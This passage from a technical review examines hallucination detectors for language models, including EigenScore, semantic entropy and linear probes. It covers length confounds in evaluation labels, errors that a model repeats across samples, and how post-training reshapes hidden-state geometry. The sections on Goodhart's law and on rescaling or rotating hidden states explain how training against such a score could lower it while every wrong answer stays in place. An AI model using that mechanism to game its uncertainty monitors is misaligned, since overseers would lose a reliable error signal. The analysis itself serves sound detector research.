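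Length can also make a detector look better than it is, because some labelling rules penalise long answers. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813", and the model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the reply's twelve words matches, so its ROUGE-L score is about 0.15. The cut-off in this study was 0.3, so this correct reply counts as a hallucination. With no example questions in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA was 29% when scored with ROUGE-L and 65% when GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

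*The Illusion of Progress* compared both rules with the verdicts of three human annotators on 200 of Mistral's answers. 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. Each rule identified 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately over-represents answers on which the two rules disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers.

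On Mistral with no examples in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.91 under ROUGE-L labels, compared with 0.82 for EigenScore. Under GPT-4o-mini's labels, length fell to 0.64 and EigenScore to 0.66. The table shows averages over the three datasets under GPT-4o-mini's labels, with either no examples or five in the prompt. Refusals count as errors.

| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
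|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Length of one answer | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

EigenScore beat the mean length of the same number of answers by at most 0.03, and lost to it in one of the four settings. So far there is little sign that the hidden states add much beyond what length provides. EigenScore may still measure something besides length, since two scores can be highly correlated and contain different information. Testing this would require comparing right and wrong answers of the same length.

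*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with labels. Length baselines were competitive when word overlap or sentence embeddings decided which answers were correct, but ranked last when a language model was the judge. If both the score and the labelling errors depend on length, that shared dependence affects the AUROC, along with any real detection. The original tests of EigenScore used word overlap and sentence embeddings, so their AUROCs of around 0.8 are probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much because the older models in those tests may write answers of different lengths.

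### Length as a sign of doubt

Length may still be a real sign of doubt, particularly when a model works through a problem in writing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length predicted errors on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. Models take more steps on hard problems and are also more likely to get them wrong, so this relation isn't just an artefact of labelling. It was about as strong in models without reasoning post-training (average AUROC 0.88) as in those with it (0.87).

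But length also transferred to new benchmarks less well than any other signal in that study. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22, depending on the model, when the researchers applied it to a benchmark it had not been fitted on. A long answer is a warning sign only when it is longer than usual for the task.

*U-Space* (2026) tested whether the length of a reasoning trace affects uncertainty estimates even when the model's certainty should not change. On four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, although the two distributions overlapped heavily. The researchers then lengthened traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty, keeping the question and answer fixed. The estimates still changed, so at least part of their sensitivity to length is unrelated to uncertainty. Some moved in opposite directions because they combined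 the values along the trace differently.

Training can easily change answer length. A developer may penalise long answers, and rewards for confidence can shorten answers to a few tokens. Either could lower EigenScore without the model learning anything. Comparisons of scores before and after training should therefore report answer lengths and, ideally, compare answers of similar length.

### Results across tasks

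*OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, is the broadest recent comparison, covering 17 datasets and extending well beyond question answering. It tested its detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers, and excluded refusals from the evaluation. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models. Lexical similarity uses the same five samples as EigenScore. SAPLMA is a probe trained on each dataset's own training split, which gives it an advantage over the other three.

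| Task | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.59–0.64 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.53–0.56 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Summarisation | 0.50–0.54 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.66–0.82 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Code | 0.54–0.77 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |
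| Tool use | 0.61–0.68 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.86–0.93 |

EigenScore did best on code. Its AUROC on the two Llama models was 0.72, the highest of any detector, and 0.77, tied for the highest. But it fell to 0.63 on Qwen3-8B and 0.54 on Qwen3-14B. One of the two code datasets, HumanEval, had only 33 test problems, but the gap between the Llama and Qwen models also appeared on the other, MBPP. EigenScore scored 0.75 and 0.78 there on the Llama models and 0.53 on both Qwen models, so its strength on code seems to depend on the model.

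Averaged over all the datasets, EigenScore beat semantic entropy on every model by 0.02 to 0.03, whereas in *The Illusion of Progress* semantic entropy was ahead by 0.03 to 0.07. On the same average, EigenScore never beat lexical similarity or perplexity, and perplexity was ahead by as much as 0.11. Perplexity was also faster, taking 4.5 seconds per 100 examples in a timing test on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 434 seconds for EigenScore.

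These results may understate how well the original EigenScore performs. The version in *OpenHalDet* averages over tokens and uses the last layer, and both choices hurt detection in the original tests. It also samples five answers at temperature 1.0 instead of ten at 0.5. But lexical similarity used the same five samples and did at least as well, so the sampling settings alone can't explain EigenScore's weak results. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B and no examples, both evaluations gave EigenScore an AUROC of 0.73.

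The low AUROCs in the table also need careful interpretation. *OpenHalDet* describes choosing each score's direction on the test set before resampling to estimate the uncertainty in its results, and none of its reported AUROCs is below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.54 could therefore come from a score that is slightly higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a direction nobody could know in advance. With only 33 test items, even random scores would have an average AUROC of nearly 0.6 if their directions were chosen this way.

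OpenHalDet has no length baseline. The closest substitute is its version of length-normalised entropy, which averages the log probabilities of whole answers but, as the formula is written, doesn't divide by their length. Longer answers usually have lower total probability, so this score should rise with length. It beat EigenScore on average for all four models, which is consistent with length contributing to its performance.

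### Scores for answers the model did not write

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports tests of three models on four datasets. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory, in this case four bits per weight. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while EigenScore scored between 0.43 and 0.53 in all 12 tests. Measures of agreement between samples did no better than 0.54.

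However, the test's design made this result almost inevitable. The benchmark supplied both a right and a wrong answer for each prompt, and the probes read the model's hidden states for whichever answer it was given. EigenScore instead measured the spread of ten new continuations of the prompt, generated without the supplied answer. That spread therefore couldn't indicate which answer the model had been given, and the expected AUROC was 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch and expects sampling methods to do better when models write their own answers.

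The probes' results may also make them look better than they are. On HaluEval, where a GPT-style model wrote the false answers, the probes averaged 0.998, and the entropy of attention in the first layer reached 0.87 to 0.94. The first layer has done little processing, so the false answers may differ from the true ones in some superficial way. Length is one possibility, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval are longer.

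### Errors that the model repeats

Self-consistent errors would escape a score based on resampling even with perfect labels and answers of equal length. Suppose ten sampled answers are identical, and let h be their shared hidden state after centring. The EigenScore is then

(ln(10‖h‖² + 0.001) + 9 ln 0.001)/10.

Whether the answer is true can affect this score only through the length of h. Doubling that length adds 0.14, while raising one eigenvalue from the floor of 0.001 to 0.1, as a slight rewording might, adds 0.46. A confidently repeated truth and a confidently repeated falsehood get almost the same score, so no threshold can reliably separate them.

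Such errors are fairly common. In a pilot test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases where every sample had the same meaning were wrong. The second figure matters more to a user who trusts unanimous answers, because it measures how often those answers are wrong. Post-training may add to these errors by making a model's answers less varied.

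In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on errors that models repeat. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all meant the same thing. In distinguishing errors from the same models' correct answers, semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The low figures almost follow from the definition, because errors chosen for never varying have little or no semantic entropy. Some correct answers do vary, so the errors can easily score lower than the correct answers.

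In Tan and colleagues' tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. As models improve, resampling methods may therefore miss a larger share of their errors. Tan and colleagues didn't test EigenScore, but it also relies on disagreement between samples. In *OpenHalDet*, its AUROC on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions was only 0.52 to 0.61.

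A model can also become consistent about an error because it has already written a related one, and every new sample continues from that text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later ones, using long answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first claims by nearly four to one. The comparison included only false claims, so it shows that semantic entropy becomes a weaker signal but not how well it would still separate false claims from true ones.

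Hidden states contain some information about repeated, or self-consistent, errors that the spread of sampled answers misses. Tan and colleagues' probes, when trained and tested on the same dataset, reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. Probes trained on a different dataset reached only 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second probe, which read another model's hidden states for the same answers, raised the same-dataset AUROCs by up to 0.08. This helped because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. The second model's hidden states for a given text would also stay the same if further training changed only the first model.

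## Why can training change the geometry without improving the answers?

Most training losses depend only on a language model's output probabilities, and many arrangements of hidden states produce the same probabilities. A score computed from the arrangement can therefore fall while the model gives every answer, right or wrong, as often as before.

This argument is based on the formulas and the models' architecture, so it shows which changes are possible but not whether any training run has made them. Researchers have observed some cases in image classifiers.

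### Rescaling, rotating and shifting hidden states

Each layer adds an update to a token's hidden state rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Before computing its update, each layer normalises its input. Llama models do this with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying the input by a constant leaves the result unchanged.

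If someone halves the vectors that a model assigns to its input tokens and every update that the layers add, every hidden state becomes half as long. But each layer still gets the same normalised input, and the final normalisation removes the factor before the model computes its output probabilities. The model's behaviour therefore stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

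In the earlier example of three mutually orthogonal answers of length 1, halving the lengths cuts each eigenvalue from 1 to 0.25 and lowers EigenScore from about 0 to about −1.38. The directions don't change, and the effective rank is still 3. Three full-length answers with pairwise cosines of 0.9 scored −1.19, so someone looking only at EigenScore could mistake the drop for a sign that the answers are converging on one meaning.

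The size of the drop depends on how many of the answers are exact repeats, because eigenvalues at the floor of 0.001 can't fall further. With ten answers and reasonably long vectors, halving the vectors' length lowers EigenScore by about 1.39 if all ten answers differ, but by only 0.14 if they are identical. Scores for varied and repeated answers move closer together, so a threshold chosen beforehand no longer fits. The ranking can also change. Three answers with pairwise cosines of 0.9 score higher at full length than two identical answers and one orthogonal to them, but at a fifth of the length they score lower, at −4.26 against −4.21.

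Rotating the activations is a second change that can leave the outputs the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for models that use RMSNorm. They rotate the input vectors, undo the rotation where each layer reads the residual stream, reapply it where the layer writes, and undo it once more at the output. RMSNorm doesn't interfere because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that rotation also preserves the quantities that determine attention, so scores computed from attention matrices don't change.

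Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the distances between answers unchanged but moves the two main spread scores in opposite directions. For example, adding a vector of length 2 that is perpendicular to all three orthogonal answers changes the eigenvalues to 13, 1 and 1. EigenScore rises from 0 to 0.86, while effective rank falls from 3 to 2.46. Subtracting the average answer would remove the shift, but neither formula includes this step.

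| Score | All vectors rescaled by one factor | All vectors rotated together | Same vector added to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | changes | nearly unchanged | changes |
| Effective rank | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| D-Score | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| HIDE | changes, very little if γ is tiny | unchanged | unchanged |
| Average pairwise cosine | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
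| Linear probe | values change, ranking doesn't | ranking can change | values change, ranking doesn't |

Unlike the other two changes, a shift usually affects what later layers compute, because RMSNorm gives a different result for a shifted vector. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output. The centring step in Chen and colleagues' EigenScore formula removes only this kind of shift.

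### What a KL penalty leaves free

A KL penalty is zero for the halved model, because that model has the same output probabilities as the original. The penalty would therefore not oppose the halving if another term in the loss favoured a low EigenScore. More generally, the penalty's gradient reaches a hidden state only through the later layers, so it has no component in any direction that leaves the outputs unchanged.

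Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that, with an idealised final normalisation, the gradient of any loss on the outputs is perpendicular to the last hidden state. Training therefore can't lower the loss just by making that state longer or shorter. Without the final normalisation, the usual next-token loss pushes the state to grow whenever the correct token is already the model's top prediction, because larger outputs make the model more confident. In their small models, removing the final normalisation without a replacement made the outputs grow rapidly. Normalisation keeps this growth from lowering the loss, but it doesn't hold the hidden state at any particular length.

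Angles between vectors can change too, at least at the end of the network. The probability of a token depends on the dot product of the final vector f and the token's vector g. If f = (1, 1) and g = (2, 3), the product is 5. If training divides the second coordinate of every f by 10 and multiplies the second coordinate of every g by 10, the product is still 5. But two final vectors that were perpendicular, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.98. The final RMSNorm has a learned multiplier for each coordinate, so a real model could make exactly this change to the vectors that come out of that layer. Uniform rescaling and rotation don't affect effective rank, but this change would lower it.

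If two models have identical output probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, then by a known theorem an invertible linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's. The stretch above is such a map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that when the probabilities are merely very close, even this linear relationship can disappear.

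Their proof builds two models that agree on the most likely label for every input but place the labels in a different order around the space. As the vectors g get longer, almost all the probability goes to the top label, and which other labels are nearby matters less and less. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew. Yet a measure of how well linear maps can match the two sets of final vectors never rose above 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match.

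A similar rearrangement appeared in trained image classifiers. Two training runs of the same network had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed the truck cluster between automobiles and ships, and the other placed it between automobiles and horses. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they illustrate the rearrangement but not the theorem. The theorem covers only the final layer and shows that such pairs of models exist. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its reference model, so such a thorough rearrangement is much less likely.

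### Limits in a real transformer

Rotating or rescaling the hidden states leaves the outputs exactly unchanged only if the change is coordinated across the model. *ARO* (2026) explains that a rotation has to involve every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, from the input vectors to the output. Similarly, if training halved the hidden states at a middle layer alone, later updates would count for twice as much relative to those states, and the outputs would probably change.

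The architecture rules out many other changes of coordinates. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that the nonlinear steps inside a layer act on individual coordinates, so an arbitrary change of basis doesn't preserve what they compute. LayerNorm also treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it therefore doesn't commute with every rotation, although a model that uses LayerNorm can be rewritten in RMSNorm form. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) says that exact scale invariance of weight matrices is a strong idealisation, and that biases, weight decay and residual connections all break it. Weight decay, a common training term that pulls weights towards zero, would favour the halved model, which has smaller weights and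 the same outputs.

Later layers also use some of the directions that a spread score measures. If the model needs the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" to write the next word, training can't remove that difference without changing the text. This constraint may be weak at the last token of each answer, where EigenScore measures the activations. At that token, the model only has to predict what comes next, which is often an end-of-answer marker. That prediction can be the same for ten different answers, so a penalty on outputs does little to keep their vectors apart.

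Shared weights provide some protection even there, because the same matrices process every token of every text, including tokens in the middle of an answer, where the hidden states do have to differ. LoRA also couldn't exactly halve a large weight matrix, since that is a full-rank change and LoRA's small added matrices can only make low-rank changes. An approximate halving that affects only the kinds of text used in training is harder to rule out by argument.

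### Feature collapse in image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem before anyone applied EigenScore to language models. They wanted to recognise unfamiliar images, for which a classifier's predictions are unreliable, in a single pass through the network. The network turns an image into a vector of features, and researchers use a distance or density measure to estimate how far that vector lies from those of the training images. This fails when the network gives unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

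Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace one cause to the training objective. They study networks whose last stage is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training examples. The objective includes the penalty

½ log det(K + σ²I),

where K contains the similarities between the training examples' features and σ² is a noise level. The other part of the objective, which measures fit, reaches a fixed value at the optimum, so what remains is to lower the penalty. Moving features together does that. With two examples and σ² = 0.001, the log determinant is about 0 if their similarity is 0, −1.65 if it is 0.9, and −6.21 if it is 1.

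This is the closest formal parallel to training a language model for a low EigenScore, which is also the log determinant of a similarity matrix with a small constant added to the diagonal. The determinant was part of the loss here, so this is a case of gradient pressure. Collapse can also happen under incidental pressure, because an ordinary classifier may discard any information about the image that doesn't help it choose a label.

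The standard remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write it as

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂),

where f(x) is the feature vector of image x, d is a distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. If K_L is 0.5 and K_U is 2, two images 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the image from causing large jumps.

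In practice, researchers combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual layer computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix to limit its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, then the layer multiplies distances by something between 1 − c and 1 + c, so distinct inputs stay distinct. But van Amersfoort and colleagues had to set the limit to about 3 to keep the classifier accurate on the photographs in their main test. With c = 3, this argument no longer guarantees that distinct inputs stay distinct. They also acknowledge that layers that shrink the image violate the argument's conditions. The evidence for the remedy is therefore experimental.

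Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested whether the uncertainty score could pick out photographs of house numbers. For one existing Gaussian process method, the AUROC was 0.96 with the constraint and 0.50, no better than chance, without it. For another, which becomes their own method, DUE, when the constraint is added, the AUROC was 0.96 with the constraint and 0.88 without it. The unconstrained networks still classified nearly 94% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 96% for the constrained ones. A network can therefore stay accurate while its feature distances lose their value for detecting unfamiliar images. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the unconstrained networks also had a different architecture, without residual connections.

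Mukhoti and colleagues used a simpler method, DDU. They trained an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation and residual connections, then fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to its features and treated low density as uncertainty. DDU detected the house numbers about as well as an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, its AUROC was 0.59 and 0.63 with two residual networks, and 0.52 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

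A method that detects unfamiliar images may still fail to detect wrong answers. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods' scores still separated right predictions from wrong ones, which they call calibration, as images gradually changed. The changes were added noise and blur or, in simulated driving scenes, rain and fading light. All figures below are AUROCs. The first column of figures is from Mukhoti and colleagues, and the other two are from Postels and colleagues, who used different networks. SNGP is a Gaussian process method with spectral normalisation, and softmax entropy uses only the output probabilities.

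| Method | Finding house numbers | Finding errors on corrupted photographs | Finding errors in driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SNGP | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DDU | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

DDU was the best of these at finding unfamiliar images but the worst at finding errors, and in the driving scenes it was slightly worse than guessing. Methods that judge uncertainty purely from the distribution of features generally did poorly. Postels and colleagues suggest this is because features hold much information unrelated to correctness. SNGP, which takes its uncertainty from its predictions, did better. Strengthening the constraints on distances didn't reliably help. This clearly improved only one of the four methods they checked, which works by making the network preserve enough information to reconstruct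 the image.

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, add that small Lipschitz constants can cause features to bunch together. Their argument uses only the upper bound, so it is a reason not to make K_U too small, but not an objection to the lower bound.

### What carries over to language models

Good performance on the training task is no evidence that the distances between activations are still informative, whether the model is a language model or an image classifier. The mathematics of the log determinant also applies to both, because it doesn't depend on what the vectors represent.

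When an image classifier's features collapse, unfamiliar inputs land among familiar ones, whereas EigenScore would fail if different answers to the same question landed together. Results on images of house numbers can't show how often that happens. A language model also has to retain more information than a ten-way classifier does. GPT-2, for instance, chooses among about 50,000 tokens at each position and has to keep track of enough of the text to continue it.

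It is less clear that the remedy works for language models. Transformers already have residual connections, but a bi-Lipschitz constraint also requires a meaningful distance between inputs. String distance is a poor guide to meaning, since the answers "1813" and "1831" contradict each other despite using the same characters, and "Paris" and "It is Paris" agree despite looking different. Preserving string distances would therefore be wrong for EigenScore, which depends on rewordings having similar hidden states.

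### Goodhart's law

Postels and colleagues found that a score can stop working when the images change, even though nobody had optimised against it. Goodhart's law covers the case where someone does, and is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". More precisely, a correlation measured on one distribution need not hold on the distribution that optimisation produces. An AUROC of 0.86 describes the model's answers and activations before training. Training against the score produces new answers and activations, and favours those with low scores whatever the reason they are low.

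The average score can fall for several reasons:

average score = P(wrong) × average for wrong answers + P(right) × average for right answers.

In the earlier example, 20% of answers were wrong, and scores averaged 1.5 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, so the overall average was 0.3. Training could halve that average to 0.15 by eliminating half the errors. It could also lower the wrong answers' average to 0.75, which leaves every error in place and cuts the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.70. Or it could lower every score by 0.15, which changes neither the errors nor the ranking. The outcome depends on which change the training method can make most easily, and can't be predicted from the original correlation alone.

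Reward pressure and gradient pressure differ in the changes they can make. Let R(y) be the reward for an answer y, computed from the trained model's own hidden states, and p(y) the probability that the model writes it. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the model's weights has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇R(y)].

The first part changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the reward for a given answer by moving its hidden states. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first part. A loss term that differentiates through the score supplies the second. Halving all the hidden states leaves every p(y) the same, so only gradient pressure pushes directly towards halving them. Reward pressure still moves hidden states, but as a side effect of making some texts more likely than others.

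Goodhart's law still applies to reward pressure, because selecting texts is enough to change the distribution. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 150 scattered errors score an average of 2, while 50 self-consistent errors and 800 right answers both average 0. If a developer keeps only the answers that score below 1, about 739 remain and the error rate falls from 20% to 9%, a real improvement. But self-consistent errors rise from 25% to 64% of all errors, and the AUROC falls from 0.82 to about 0.61 among the remaining answers.

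Reinforcement learning does something similar more gradually, by making low-scoring answers more probable. Computing the reward on a frozen copy of the model, as in *Features as Rewards*, doesn't prevent this selection.

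## How does ordinary post-training reshape hidden states?

Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR all change the geometry of a model's activations, but in different directions and by different amounts. Most of the evidence comes from studies that weren't about uncertainty. These studies compare activations across many unrelated texts, whereas EigenScore compares the activations for several answers to one question.

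### RankMe and spectral decay

To measure this geometry, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, run thousands of texts through a model and take the last layer's hidden state at each text's final token. They compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of these vectors' covariance matrix. Dividing each one by their sum gives proportions pᵢ, and

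RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This is the same effective-rank formula, applied to one vector per text instead of ten vectors per question. It also uses variances, which are proportional to squared singular values, so the largest directions get more weight. For the earlier example of three answers with pairwise cosines of 0.9, the effective rank is 2.18 when computed from singular values and 1.34 when computed from their squares.

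*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) points out that the original RankMe used singular values and no centring, so two different statistics now share the name, and the choice between them can matter a great deal. At an intermediate layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, one direction carried 99.5% of the variance, so the covariance version of RankMe was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. The model was healthy and had not been fine-tuned. Rescaling each token's vector to a standard length raised the figure to 309. A low covariance rank is therefore not by itself a sign of damage, and one that starts near 1 can't register further compression.

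Li and colleagues also fit a power law with decay exponent α to the eigenvalues, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth. With 4,096 eigenvalues that follow the law exactly, RankMe would be about 430 for α = 1 and about 5 for α = 2. A higher α and a lower RankMe both mean that fewer directions hold most of the variation.

### The stages of Tülu's post-training

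The research institute Ai2 made Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model, by training Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during RLVR. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction.

They suggest that DPO raises the rank because its loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell a positive example from a negative one. Contrastive training is known to raise the rank of image models' features. But DPO compares the probabilities of two responses, not the distance between their hidden states, so the analogy makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. For supervised fine-tuning, they suggest that the model uses extra dimensions to memorise particular instructions and responses. Their supporting experiment varied how long a 1-billion-parameter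 model had been pretrained before fine-tuning, so it gives only indirect evidence about why fine-tuning raises the rank.

The fall during RLVR came with a change in behaviour, which Li and colleagues measured with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. They drew 512 answers per problem and, where c of them were correct, estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(512 − c, k)/C(512, k),

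where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem with only two correct answers in 512 scores 6% at k = 16 and 75% at k = 256. Pass@256 is therefore much more sensitive to rare solutions.

On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR beat its DPO starting point at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. Earlier RLVR checkpoints also beat the final one at pass@256. We would expect this if training made common solutions more common and some rare ones rarer. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one training run and a benchmark of 40 problems. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

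Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that some studies find RLVR only sharpens the model's preference for solutions it could already produce, while others find that prolonged training adds new abilities. A fall in rank doesn't settle this. During the pretraining of six models, lower rank, as measured by RankMe, went with higher accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The correlations were between −0.62 and −0.89, though rank and accuracy may both have changed just because training went on.

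RankMe also doesn't show which directions the model's accuracy depends on. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2-7B, its SciQ accuracy fell from 97% to 16%, but when they removed only those ten, it stayed at 97%. The lower-variance directions therefore held much of the useful information. They could also hold information about errors, so RankMe might fall while that information remains, or stay level while it disappears.

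The result also depends on which texts and layers the researcher chooses. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on time series (sequences of numerical measurements). The average effective rank of its hidden states fell from about 165 to 25 on ordinary text, but fell only moderately on time series. During fine-tuning, the early and late layers lost rank and the middle layers gained it. We therefore can't infer from a fall at Tülu's last layer what happened at the middle layer that EigenScore uses.

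### How far activations move

A change in rank doesn't measure how far the activations have moved. Several studies find that supervised fine-tuning moves them further than reinforcement learning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models that the two methods had trained to similar performance on a new task. It measured each model's similarity to its starting point using CKNNA, which is based on whether inputs keep the same close neighbours in activation space. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

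*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a similar contrast in features, which are recurring patterns that researchers extract from activations. Supervised fine-tuning created many new features and suppressed many old ones, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes.

*PRISM* (2026) reports even less movement during reinforcement learning. It measured this with linear CKA, which compares how two models' activations represent similarities between inputs. A score of 1 means the geometry is the same apart from rotation and overall scale. Scores stayed above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three kinds of text. An earlier stage of continued training on selected data moved the activations more.

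A high CKA can coexist with the falling rank in Tülu because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and 500 others have 0.02 each, so that RankMe is 45. If training erased all 500 small directions, RankMe would fall to 1 and CKA would still be 0.999. EigenScore uses logarithms of eigenvalues, which makes it particularly sensitive to small ones, so it could change a lot even when CKA is high.

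The distance between the average activations of two classes is a more relevant measure for detectors. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared this distance before and after training for concepts such as stereotyping. Supervised fine-tuning shrank it for several concepts and left others nearly unchanged, while RLVR largely preserved both the distances and the separation between classes. Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty had an intermediate effect. If training also shrank the distance between right and wrong answers without changing the spread within each class, a probe's AUROC would fall. However, the study covered concepts related to alignment, not whether answers were correct.

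### Stable spectra in the weights

Other researchers look at the weight matrices that produce the activations. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix's mapping from input vectors to output vectors into separate routes. Each route takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value and outputs the result along another direction. Training can change the singular values, the directions, or both.

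Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured both kinds of change. For directions, they computed the angles between the leading singular directions before and after training. For strengths, they used

‖σ_after − σ_before‖ / ‖σ_before‖,

where σ is the list of a matrix's singular values. RLVR left the singular values almost the same and rotated the leading directions only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both substantially more. They saw the same small changes from reinforcement learning in models trained to use tools, and from preference training with DPO.

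Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, seem to contradict this. They studied 12 chains of training stages, each starting from a pretrained model, across eight model families with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both preserved the spectrum almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 between the lists of singular values before and after training in every case.

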